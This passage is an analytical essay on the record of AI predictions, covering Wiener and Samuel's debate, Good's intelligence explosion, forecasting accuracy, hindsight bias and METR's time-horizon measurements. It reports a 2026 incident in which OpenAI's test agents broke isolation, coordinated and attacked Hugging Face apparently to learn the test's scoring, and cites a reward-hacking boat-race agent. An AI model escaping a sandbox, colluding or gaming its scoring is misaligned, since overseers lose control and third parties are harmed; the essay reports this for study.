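Arthur Samuel of IBM, who wrote the checkers program, thought Wiener had misread it. In September 1960 he published a rebuttal in the same journal, *Science*. In a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by the programmer's rules, and that a machine can do nothing until someone has told it how to proceed.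 Anyone who thinks otherwise, he wrote, must either believe in magic or think that human will is an illusion.

Samuel agreed with more of Wiener's article than the word "refutation" suggests. He granted that machines, including cars, can outdo their designers and can be dangerous. He also agreed that people should be careful about the purpose they give a machine. Someone who wants the house at 70°F in the morning should not set the thermostat to 32°F. But once it is set to 70°F, they can go to sleep without worrying that it will choose another temperature for reasons of its own. Samuel saw no way for a machine to develop wishes of its own, however elaborately it carried out human wishes.

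Other computer scientists held the same view. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a magazine feature that also included an interview with Wiener, Robert Fano of MIT said that a computer is like a knife, dangerous only in irresponsible hands. Samuel (1962) called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man" in *Artificial Intelligence*.

Samuel explained his reasons at more length to a *Fortune* journalist in *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964). He said the program beat him only because its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in seconds an analysis that would take a person years. He expected people to write programs that modify their own rules, and even programs that design more powerful machines, but he thought people would stay in charge because they would first have to understand how to write such programs. He acknowledged that an artificial brain that acts independently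 might be an exception, but he put the chance of building a reasonable copy of a brain at about the chance that every American would have a heart attack on the same night.

Samuel and Wiener agreed about how the program worked. Samuel had supplied the features to score and the procedure for adjusting their weights, but the final weights came from the games. The program and the games fully determined those weights, so in that sense Samuel was right that nothing new had appeared. But a "subsidiary intention" may still be one that no programmer would have approved, and Wiener worried that the programmer could not tell in advance, or in time, what would result.

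Like the doubters in the disputes over chain reactions and CFCs, Samuel gave a sound answer to a narrower question. He showed that a checkers program has no will, and concluded that people would stay in control. That conclusion also assumes that nobody can build an intelligent machine without understanding how it works. The assumption was sensible in 1960, when programmers wrote every rule, but it has failed since. Developers now design a training procedure that sets a language model's billions of weights, and nobody can fully explain what those weights do.

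### What happened to Wiener's claim

For a long time, events seemed to support Samuel. Samuel (1981) returned to the argument in draft comments on a 1952 paper by Wiener. He wrote of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and thought it ironic that Wiener, who died in 1964, had not lived to see that his fears were largely unjustified. He also identified two opposite errors in Wiener's forecasts. Wiener had expected the automatic factory too soon because, like most people, he underestimated how hard it is for a machine to see. He had also denied that machines would soon translate languages, turn speech into writing or do the work of file clerks, although handling information became the computer's main use. Samuel admitted in one draft that recent progress in chips would have made Wiener even more worried.

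More than seventy years after Wiener's first warnings, Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* also concluded that his prophecies had not come true. That is fair for his 1949 draft for the *New York Times*, which predicted factories almost without employees and an industrial revolution of "unmitigated cruelty", because the mass unemployment he feared has not arrived. The conclusion is harder to defend for his warning that machines could pursue goals too literally and act too fast for people to intervene, because both problems had already occurred by then, though separately.

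Speed caused trouble first, in August 2012, when faulty trading software at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, turned 212 customer orders into millions of unwanted trades. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes while its staff tried to work out what was wrong. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then both at OpenAI, describes a program that pursued its goal too literally. OpenAI had trained it to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program learned to steer in circles through the same few targets, crashing and catching fire as it went. It scored about 20% more than human players and never finished the race.

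From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to use. An independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, was published in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the main aim seemed to be finding out how the test's scoring worked, which is close to the "victory on points" that Wiener warned about. OpenAI's own account, the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, also appeared in August and says the company did not find until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

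Samuel could still have said that people built the agents, asked them to hack and failed to seal the test environment. LeCun similarly blames leaky sandboxes for this kind of incident. This is a reasonable account of who was responsible and what to fix. Samuel's reassurance still fails, because the agents chose a target that nobody had given them and their operators understood what had happened a week too late. However, the delay may be due as much to poor monitoring as to the agents' speed, and people did contain the damage. The mechanism Wiener described has therefore occurred without the national catastrophe he linked to it.

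### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime German naval codes, supplied the idea behind many later warnings. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could in turn design a better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

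He had sketched the process in 1962, when he guessed that the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Going from there to the intelligence of a baby would mainly take more money, and going on to that of a baby Newton would take only a little more. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it for a better design.

Good's definition implies that the machine can improve on its own design, but not that the improvements will continue. Suppose the first redesign adds one unit of ability and each later one adds r times as much as the one before. The total gain, 1 + r + r² + r³ and so on, never exceeds 2 if r is one half, but grows without limit if r is 1 or more. Good in effect assumed that r would be large enough, but he had no data on it. Each redesign also takes time, because even a brilliant designer has to wait for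 factories to make chips and for experiments to finish. People who doubt an intelligence explosion will happen usually think r will be small or the waits will be long.

Good thought that someone would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones, which begins the process he described, but people still direct the work. In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others wrote in a joint paper that an intelligence explosion had not yet occurred. Several of them take the possibility very seriously, so they had no obvious reason to play down signs of one.

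The 1965 paper opens with the claim that humanity's survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so calling it a warning is also misleading. Good later reversed his view of the outcome but kept the same mechanism. James Barrat reports in *Our Final Invention* (2013) that in 1998 Good suspected "survival" should be replaced with "extinction".

### Dates

Like Good, Herbert Simon got the date wrong. Simon, who had helped write some of the first AI programs, predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would discover an important mathematical theorem. Burck found that he still stood by the forecast in 1964. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years late. In 1965 Simon went further and wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do, but in 2026 they still can't.

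Those who doubted that AI was dangerous were no better at predicting dates. Samuel told Burck that in twenty years or so business people might discuss problems with computers almost as they did with other employees. That would have been about 1984, but it took nearly three times as long, until the language models of the 2020s. Marvin Minsky of MIT hoped for a reasonable conversation with a machine within ten years, or five if researchers worked hard, but said it might never come if they loafed.

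Some unnamed friends of Wiener made the best forecast of the period, that a machine would play master-level chess in 10 to 25 years. Belle, a chess computer at Bell Laboratories, reached a master's rating in 1983, which was 23 years after Wiener's article appeared. Wiener declined to give a date because he was not a chess expert. His friends were forecasting one well-defined skill that programs already had to some degree, and they gave a wide range of years.

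The researchers John Kelly and Oliver Selfridge explained why the dates of larger advances were hard to judge. Burck quotes them comparing people in their field to pioneers on the edge of a new continent who have tested their axes on twigs. In principle the pioneers can cut down any tree, but some trees may be miles thick, and the continent might be two light-years across. Kelly and Selfridge saw no obstacle that would make their tools useless. So someone in 1964 could have good reason to think machines would one day converse, but almost no basis for predicting when.

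### Dreyfus and the limits of early AI

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who taught at MIT, was the most persistent critic of these forecasts. In a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US military, he argued that AI researchers repeatedly had an early success in game playing, problem solving, translation or pattern recognition, announced that the rest would follow, and then stalled.

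Dreyfus thought they stalled because people don't think by searching through possibilities according to rules. A good chess player has a vague awareness of the whole board, which draws attention to the area that matters before the player starts counting out moves. People also tell the essential features of a situation from the accidental ones without checking a list. He argued that people can't write out much of what they know as separate facts, so a program made of facts and rules would never have enough of them.

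AI researchers replied angrily. Seymour Papert of MIT answered in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, which has a chapter headed "Liars?" and sections on whether Simon had hidden the field's difficulties. In 1967 Dreyfus lost at chess to a program written by Richard Greenblatt, a programmer at MIT, which delighted Dreyfus's opponents.

Dreyfus was right on the larger question for decades. Programs built from hand-written rules never could handle ordinary language or scenes, and funders lost patience with them in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s. He had less success with his stronger conclusion, that further progress in the hardest areas would require an entirely different sort of computer, whose only prototype was the human brain. The systems that eventually made that progress are neural networks, which are loosely modelled on the brain. They learn from examples instead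 of following written rules, much as his diagnosis would suggest, but they run on digital computers, which he thought unsuitable.

Dreyfus's success is of little help in judging AI's dangers, because he assessed what computers could do, whereas Joseph Weizenbaum, another critic at MIT, asked what people should let them do. A reader who trusted Dreyfus in 1965 would have been right to ignore Simon's deadline but unprepared for the 2020s.

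### The record of AI predictions

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), by Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, examined whether these failures were typical. It used a database of 257 published predictions, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. The dates differed by decades. The most common prediction was 15 to 25 years after the time of writing, and experts seemed to do no better than anyone else. The researchers argued that this was to be expected, because people develop good judgement by practising on similar problems and quickly learning whether they were right, which nobody can do for the arrival of human-level AI. They also examined five famous cases in detail, including that of Dreyfus, whom they credited with seeing real weaknesses that the specialists had missed.

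The finding about experts and non-experts was based on a spreadsheet error in an earlier paper by Armstrong and Sotala. They had misread a column that recorded how each person arrived at a prediction as a record of who was an expert. Katja Grace, who had also investigated Szilard's predictions, reported the error in 2016, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. When Grace and her colleagues sorted the forecasters by occupation, researchers working specifically on general AI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers did, though this doesn't show which group is right.

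In *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?* (2016), Luke Muehlhauser found that the best-known predictions of the 1950s and 1960s exaggerate how optimistic the field was. People still quote Simon because he was bold and wrong, but they cannot quote a researcher who privately guessed that AI would take a hundred years. The most reliable result of the 2014 study is the wide disagreement over dates, which does not depend on the spreadsheet error and means that, if published dates differ by decades, most of them must be wrong by a lot.

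### The claims scored

The table separates the claims about mechanisms from those about dates, and gives their state in October 2026.

| Claim | Date given | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Turing: a computer will often pass as human in a five-minute test | About 2000 | Occurred, but wrong on timing by about 25 years |
| Turing: machines will take control | None | Still open |
| Wiener: fast machines will pursue badly specified goals before people can stop them | None | Occurred on a small scale |
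| Wiener: this will cause a national catastrophe | None | Still open |
| Samuel: machines do only what people have instructed them how to do | Always | Wrong for machines that learn |
| Wiener's friends: master-level chess | 1970 to 1985 | Occurred on time |
| Simon: a computer will be world chess champion | 1967 | Occurred, but wrong on timing by 30 years |
| Simon: machines will do any human work | 1985 | Wrong on timing; still open |
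| Good: an ultraintelligent machine | By 2000 | Wrong on timing; still open |
| Good: an intelligence explosion will follow | None | Still open |
| Dreyfus: rule-based AI will stall | None | Occurred |
| Dreyfus: the hardest problems need a different kind of computer | None | Partly occurred: different methods, same kind of computer |

This kind of scoring favours people who gave no date. Simon's forecasts had deadlines, and they failed. Turing set no deadline for machines taking control, so the passage of time cannot prove him wrong. Wiener's claim deserves more credit than Turing's because he described the intermediate steps, which observers could recognise when they happened. Good's claim can be tested in the same way, well before any intelligence explosion, by measuring whether each round of AI-assisted research yields more than the last.

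## Hindsight, false alarms and how much a correct warning proves

To readers in 2026, who know what happened, Wiener's worry about fast machines that follow instructions literally looks perceptive and Simon's deadlines look foolish. That knowledge changes how they read old forecasts and also affects which ones they come across.

### Hindsight bias

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured the first of these effects in experiments published in 1975 and reprinted by a medical journal as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). He gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read only the passage and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Four other groups read the same passage with an added sentence that presented one of the outcomes as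 what had happened. Each group got a different outcome, so three of the four were false.

Fischhoff asked students how likely a British victory was in light of a passage they had read. Those who didn't know the outcome gave it a 34% chance on average, but those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. He made 24 such comparisons across four events. In all 24, people who had been told an outcome rated it as more likely than people who hadn't, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

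The students' beliefs about who had won also affected which facts they thought mattered. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who thought the British had won rated this detail 5.8 out of 7 for relevance, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1. Similarly, a reader of Szilard's patent who knows about Hiroshima notices the parts that fit later events more readily than the clusters of imaginary neutrons.

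In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students an outcome and asked them to answer as if they did not know it. They still rated its probability 9.2 points higher than students who didn't know. When he asked others to guess what uninformed students had answered, the gap was 8.7 points. With Ruth Beyth, he also asked people to forecast the results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, and later to recall their forecasts. They overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. People who say they saw something coming may therefore be sincere but mistaken, so a dated, written forecast is much better evidence than a memory.

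Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures, including a preregistered study from 2025. Other studies over fifty years have found hindsight bias in many settings, so the size of Fischhoff's effect is more in doubt than the existence of the bias. Warning people about the bias does little to reduce it.

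Hindsight bias is unfair to both sides in a dispute about a technology. After a harm occurs, people who doubted the warnings seem reckless, and the warnings themselves seem obvious. If no harm occurs, the same kind of warning seems hysterical.

### Which prophets people remember

Suppose 1,024 people each answer ten yes-or-no questions about the future by tossing a coin. On average, one of them will get all ten right. If journalists interview only that person, their readers will see a perfect record that is due entirely to chance.

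A single forecaster can produce the same effect by making many predictions. The software engineer Dan Luu, who scored the records of well-known futurists, points out that someone who makes 500 predictions and gets 4% of them right has 20 successes to advertise. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has claimed to be right 86% of the time. Luu checked a list of predictions that an admirer of Kurzweil's had cited to support that figure, and judged 7% of them correct.

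Doubters, by contrast, tend to be remembered when they were wrong. People still quote Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power as "moonshine" because nuclear power arrived, but they rarely quote the many physicists who correctly dismissed perpetual-motion machines, because there is no story to tell about them. A collection of famous remarks therefore tends to make people who warn look more reliable than they are and people who doubt look less reliable.

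### How many warnings are right

An example with invented numbers shows how large this distortion can be. Of 1,000 new technologies, 50 prove seriously harmful. Critics warn about 80% of the harmful ones and 20% of the rest. That gives 40 correct warnings and 190 false alarms, so only about 17% of their 230 warnings are right.

More generally, let h be the share of technologies that are harmful, d the share of harmful ones that critics warn about, and f the share of harmless ones that they warn about, which is their false-alarm rate. Then:

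share of warnings that are right = hd / (hd + (1 − h)f)

With h at 5% and d at 80%, the result depends heavily on f:

| False-alarm rate | Correct warnings | False alarms | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40 | 19 | 68% |
| 10% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 20% | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| 40% | 40 | 380 | 10% |
| 80% | 40 | 760 | 5% |

In the last row, critics warn about harmless and harmful technologies at the same rate, so their warnings are no better than picking technologies at random. False alarms matter so much because there are 19 harmless technologies for every harmful one. If the critics in the original example spotted all 50 harmful technologies instead of 40, the share of their warnings that are correct would rise only from 17% to 21%. Halving their false-alarm rate instead would raise it to 30%.

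The same critics warned about 80% of the 50 disasters, but 83% of the 230 warnings were false alarms. A historian's view of the critics will therefore depend on whether the historian starts with the disasters or the warnings. Collections of ignored warnings, like the European Environment Agency's, start with the disasters.

Counting right answers can exaggerate the doubters' foresight just as much. Someone who never warned about anything would miss every disaster but still be right about 950 of the 1,000 technologies. The critics would be right about only 800: the 40 harmful ones they warned about and the 760 harmless ones they left alone.

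One correct warning is even weaker evidence about the person who gave it. Suppose some people warn about 80% of all technologies, harmful or not. They are just as likely as the critics in the example to warn about a harmful one, so a correct warning can't show which kind of person gave it. But the critics keep quiet about 80% of harmless technologies and the indiscriminate people about only 20%, so each time someone keeps quiet about a harmless technology, it is evidence, by a factor of four, that the person is a critic. To know how much skill lay behind Henderson's forecast about leaded petrol, we would need to know which other products he had considered and not worried about, and historians rarely have that information.

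### When precaution pays

A warning can be probably wrong and still worth acting on. Suppose a precaution costs C and would fully prevent a loss L that has probability p. On average the precaution saves p × L, so it pays when:

p > C / L

If a precaution costs 1 and prevents a loss of 50, it is worth taking when the chance of harm is above 1/50, or 2%. The critics' warnings are right 17% of the time, well above this threshold. Taking precautions against all 230 technologies they warned about would cost 230 and prevent losses of 2,000. Covering the other 770 technologies, of which 10 are harmful, would cost another 770 and prevent losses of only 500. Precautions are therefore worth their cost where the critics gave warnings, but not elsewhere, even though most of the warnings are false alarms.

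The answer depends on how much the precaution costs and how well it works. If it costs a quarter of the loss, the threshold is 25%, and heeding the warnings would cost more than it saved. If it costs 2% of the loss but works only half the time, the threshold rises from 2% to 4%. Two people can therefore give the same probability and reach opposite conclusions about what to do, as Fermi and Rabi did with their 10%.

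The American swine flu programme of 1976 is an example of this with real money at stake. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume, describes the case. In January, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. Until then, every new strain had led to a major epidemic. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population and said he would "gamble on the side of caution".

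The flu pandemic of 1957 had cost the United States about $7 billion, roughly 52 times what Ford requested. On those figures, the programme was worth its cost if the chance of a similar pandemic was above about 2%. The experts who advised Ford had good reason to think the chance was much higher.

The swine flu pandemic feared in 1976 never came. By mid-December officials had received 107 reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths, and had stopped the vaccination programme because the disease was more common among vaccinated people. The press called the programme incompetent. Hansen and Tickner think the decision to vaccinate wasn't obviously wrong, even in hindsight.

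But the arithmetic was less favourable than it looked. Federal, state and local spending came to about $124 million, and lawsuits probably cost about $100 million more. Only 40 million of some 200 million Americans received the vaccine. If those vaccinations had prevented a fifth of a $7 billion loss, the threshold would have been about 16%. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the signs were clearer, but the committee never properly discussed this. The director of the Center for Disease Control, which the committee advised, reportedly thought that distributing the vaccine would take too long once people were falling ill.

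Human extinction is such a great loss that C / L is close to zero, so the rule would seem to justify almost any precaution against almost any predicted extinction, however unlikely. This is a good objection to arguments that rest on tiny probabilities. It is weaker against someone like Hubinger, who thinks the chance is more than 10%. To answer him, a skeptic has to argue about whether that figure has any basis, whether the proposed precaution would work, and what people would lose if useful AI arrived later.

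### Alleged false alarms

Critics of regulation have compiled long lists of scares that they consider groundless. Hansen and Tickner collected 88 of these cases and examined each one. They had first published the analysis with a colleague in a journal article, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). A case counted as a false alarm only if a government had imposed rules and there was later "high confidence" that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. Their verdicts were:

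| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The evidence was still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| The risk was real | 28 |
| Nobody had regulated the activity | 11 |
| The critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| The precaution created, or would have created, another risk | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The people who compiled the lists had dismissed 28 real risks, including the destruction of the ozone layer, global warming and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. The false alarms concerned swine flu, the sweetener saccharin, irradiated food and a disease of maize. Saccharin had caused bladder cancer in rats, and scientists learned only later that it does so through a mechanism that does not seem to apply to people.

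Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them is misplaced, but this conclusion is too strong for their numbers. They excluded the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, because no government restricted the vaccine. It was still a false alarm in the ordinary sense, since large studies found no link and the scare led parents in Britain to refuse the vaccine. Proving something harmless is also very hard. At the time, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans.

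If we compare the 28 real risks only with the four official false alarms, 88% of the warnings were right. The figure drops to 65% if all the unregulated cases were also false alarms, and to 37% if the uncertain ones were too. We can't use any of these figures to estimate how often warnings in general are right, because the sample includes only warnings that somebody had already attacked, and nobody knows how many others were made and forgotten.

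### Famines and technology panics

The biologist Paul Ehrlich raised one of the clearest false alarms of the last century in *The Population Bomb* (1968), which forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines killed far fewer people than that during the decade, and the world's death rate fell. Farmers in Asia were already planting new varieties of wheat and rice that produced much more grain.

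Ehrlich's prediction was wrong even if people prevented the famines, because he had written that they would come in spite of any crash programme and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the death rate. Decades later he still thought the book had been too optimistic. Fear of overpopulation also did harm by helping to justify India's sterilisation campaign of 1975 to 1977, in which officials pressured millions of people to have the operation.

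Alarm about new media follows a more regular pattern, which the Cambridge psychologist Amy Orben described in 2020 in "The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics". In 1941 an American paediatrician reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Adults had worried about novels before that, and they later worried about television, video games and smartphones. In Orben's account, politicians respond to each panic by asking researchers for answers. The researchers have no general theory of how technologies affect children, so they start almost from nothing, and the public moves on to a newer device before they can agree on anything.

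If people become alarmed about every new medium, their alarm is little evidence that any particular one is harmful, as in the last row of the table of false-alarm rates. This is a fair reason to discount a general feeling that AI is corrupting the young. It is a weaker reason to discount a warning that specifies a mechanism, as Wiener's did, because a mechanism can be checked. Nor does a technology prove harmless just because the panic about it fades, since on Orben's account researchers often never found out whether it was.

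### The year-2000 bug

Many twentieth-century computer programs stored years as two digits, so 2000 would look the same as 1900. Engineers warned that these programs would fail, and some commentators predicted blackouts and a banking collapse. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

Programmers say the Y2K repairs worked. Skeptics reply that countries which had done much less, such as Italy and Russia, also entered the year 2000 without serious trouble. But those countries relied less on computers, benefited from corrected software that others had paid for, and could wait and repair whatever broke. The comparison is stronger evidence against the most expensive preparations than against repairs in general.

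The narrow warning about the year 2000 bug, that unrepaired programs would fail, was correct. An engineer could set the clock forward on such a program and watch it fail. Some faults also went unrepaired. A computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and 154 of them received wrong estimates of their chance of having a baby with Down's syndrome. But no test on a single program could show whether thousands of failures at once would have brought down banks or power grids, so it remains unclear whether the warning of collapse was correct.

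It is easier to tell whether a precaution prevented harm when independent evidence shows what would have happened without it, as a river's height does for a flood barrier. Another way is to remove the precaution and see whether harm follows, as biologists did when they relaxed the rules on recombinant DNA. This is an option only when the harm would be tolerable if it occurred. If AI companies adopt strict safeguards and no catastrophe follows, people who expected one and people who doubted it will both be able to claim they were right.

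### Records of futurists

A fairer test would choose people for some reason other than being right, then score everything they predicted. Arb Research, a small research firm, tried this with Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who became famous for their science fiction, using only their non-fiction. The table covers predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead and leaves out ambiguous results. The last column covers only those that went well beyond what people expected at the time.

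| | Right | Wrong | Share right | Share right, hardest predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 44% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 47% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 32% | 6% |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and that people would read documents on their phone screens. He also wrongly expected ground vehicles to hover. Arb's report *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022) concludes that the three writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

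Holden Karnofsky commissioned the study while he was helping to run Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, he argues that if novelists' casual guesses come true this often, careful forecasts about AI deserve to be taken seriously.

Luu's assessment was much harsher. He checked futurists from a Wikipedia list and found that none had a good record. Of those he could score properly, the business writer Patrick Dixon did best, with 10% accuracy. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% on the part of his book that Luu read. Luu blames the futurists for applying one big idea, such as exponential growth, to subjects they barely understood.

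Much of the disagreement between assessments comes from which forecasters were assessed and how strictly. Kurzweil says 86% of his predictions were correct, while Luu puts the figure at 7%. Karnofsky cites two other assessments of Kurzweil, one that found about as many true predictions as false ones for 2009 and one that found nearly three false ones for every true one for 2019. These scores cover partly different predictions, but they also depend on how much credit the assessor gives for predictions that were nearly right.

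Karnofsky admits that there is no natural standard for a good score. Some of Heinlein's successes were predictions that nobody would invent things like time travel. The economist Bryan Caplan has reported winning all 23 of his public bets, mostly by betting against bold claims. Luu points out that this method can't identify a big change until it is already very likely.

Karnofsky adds that forecasts about AI may turn out like Asimov's, with about half of the hard ones right, or like Heinlein's, close to worthless. He thinks this uncertainty is still reason enough to take the most dramatic forecasts seriously. The precaution threshold partly supports this view, because a forecast can be worth acting on without being likely. But he assumes that the success rate of predictions about telephones and space travel also applies to predictions about the fate of humanity. If catastrophes are much rarer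 than new gadgets, a smaller share of warnings about them will come true. In the earlier example, if 5 technologies in 1,000 were harmful instead of 50, only 2% of the critics' warnings would be correct. The people who forecast short-range questions most accurately also have not given consistently higher or lower estimates of AI risk.

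## Judging how fast a technology will improve

Estimates of AI's long-run effects depend partly on how quickly AI will improve. Simon and Samuel had almost nothing to measure when they judged this in the 1960s, and they were wrong by decades. Forecasters now have years of measurements, but they still have to decide how the trend will continue. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people are bad at extrapolating exponential growth.

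### Exponential growth bias

A quantity that grows linearly gains the same amount every year, while one that grows exponentially multiplies by the same factor, so its yearly gains keep getting larger.

In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed students at Penn State a pollution index for the years 1970 to 1974. It read 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and the students had to guess the figure for 1979. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is roughly 22,000. People typically guess far too low. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, a follow-up paper, gives the model that described their answers. If the true growth factor per step is eᵇ, people continue the series as if it were:

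perceived factor = α × e^(βb)

Here α is 1 or slightly more, and β is usually below 0.2. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, someone would perceive the growth factor of 2.7 in the pollution example as 1.2, and continuing from 148 would reach only about 400 by 1979.

As the follow-up's title indicates, showing people a longer series does not help. Timmers and Wagenaar found in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* that people make considerably smaller errors when the series is inverted so that the numbers fall, for example by giving the land available per person instead of the number of people per square kilometre.

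The economists Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, defined exponential growth bias as the tendency to "linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively". They found that households with more of the bias borrow more and save less. Levy and Tasoff, in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, proposed a simpler model with one parameter, α, which measures how accurately a person perceives growth (it is not the α in the earlier formula). If something grows at rate i for T periods, the person expects it to multiply by:

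(1 + αi)ᵀ + (1 − α)iT

When α is 1, the second term vanishes and the person's estimate is exactly right. When α is 0, the formula becomes 1 + iT, a straight line. If a quantity doubles every year for five years (i = 100%, T = 5), it becomes 32 times as large. A person with an α of 0 expects it to become 6 times as large, and one with an α of 0.6 expects 12.5 times.

Levy and Tasoff estimated α for a representative sample of Americans, who answered questions about investments online and earned money for accurate answers. They could have used a calculator, but about a third had an α of 0, and the median was 0.6. Neither age nor education made a difference. *Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence* (Levy and Tasoff, 2017) reports a later laboratory experiment in which people also overestimated how well they could answer such questions. Studies cited in *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious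 Diseases* found the bias even in people with advanced training in mathematics.

The bias can also affect whether people accept a precaution. In March 2020 Lammers and colleagues told Americans how many people had COVID-19 and how fast the number was doubling, then asked them to predict the next 15 days. According to *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti-Corona Measures*, people saw the growth as largely linear. Taking them through the arithmetic in steps reduced the error and increased their support for social distancing.

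It is less clear that exponential growth bias explains disagreements among AI researchers. Experiments on the bias test intuition, but researchers can plot the data on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth appears as a straight line. The bias probably does more harm when people reject a forecast because it sounds absurd than when they build a model.

### A year of AI progress

METR, the organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack, publishes the best-known measure of AI progress. It has about 230 tasks, mostly in software, and works out how long each would take a skilled person. It then records how often an AI model succeeds at each task and fits a curve:

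chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

In this formula, t is the time a person needs for a task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are rather than how long the AI works, since models usually finish much faster than people do.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Suppose that a forecaster in February 2025 had known both figures and wanted to predict the best model a year later. The forecast would have depended on how the forecaster continued the line:

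| Method | Forecast for February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Straight line through the two points | 1.5 hours |
| Doubling every 7 months, METR's trend since 2019 | 3.3 hours |
| Exponential curve through the two points (doubling every 5.6 months) | 4.4 hours |
| Doubling every 4 months | 8 hours |
| METR's measurement for Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |

The straight-line forecast was too low by a factor of eight. A forecaster who understood exponential growth and used the seven-month doubling trend would still have been too low by a factor of almost four, because growth had sped up. METR's first report had mentioned that horizons might now be doubling every three to five months, but the blog post *METR Time Horizons* notes that only six data points supported that idea.

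People who work on these measurements have also underestimated progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes forecasts that a METR researcher made in early 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. About a month later, the researcher already felt that the forecasts for software were much too conservative.

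The 12-hour figure is less precise than it looks. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model that had raised the estimated horizons of recent models by up to about a quarter. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) then tested other reasonable choices. Leaving out METR's public tasks reduces Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and the drop comes almost entirely from a handful of them on which the model did very well. Better performance can also lower the estimate. If Opus 4.6 had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have been 9 hours instead of 12, because the fitted curve would have been steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

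Long tasks are the weakest part of the data. METR judged that 31 tasks in its collection would take a person eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. METR warns on the page where it posts new results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that values above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

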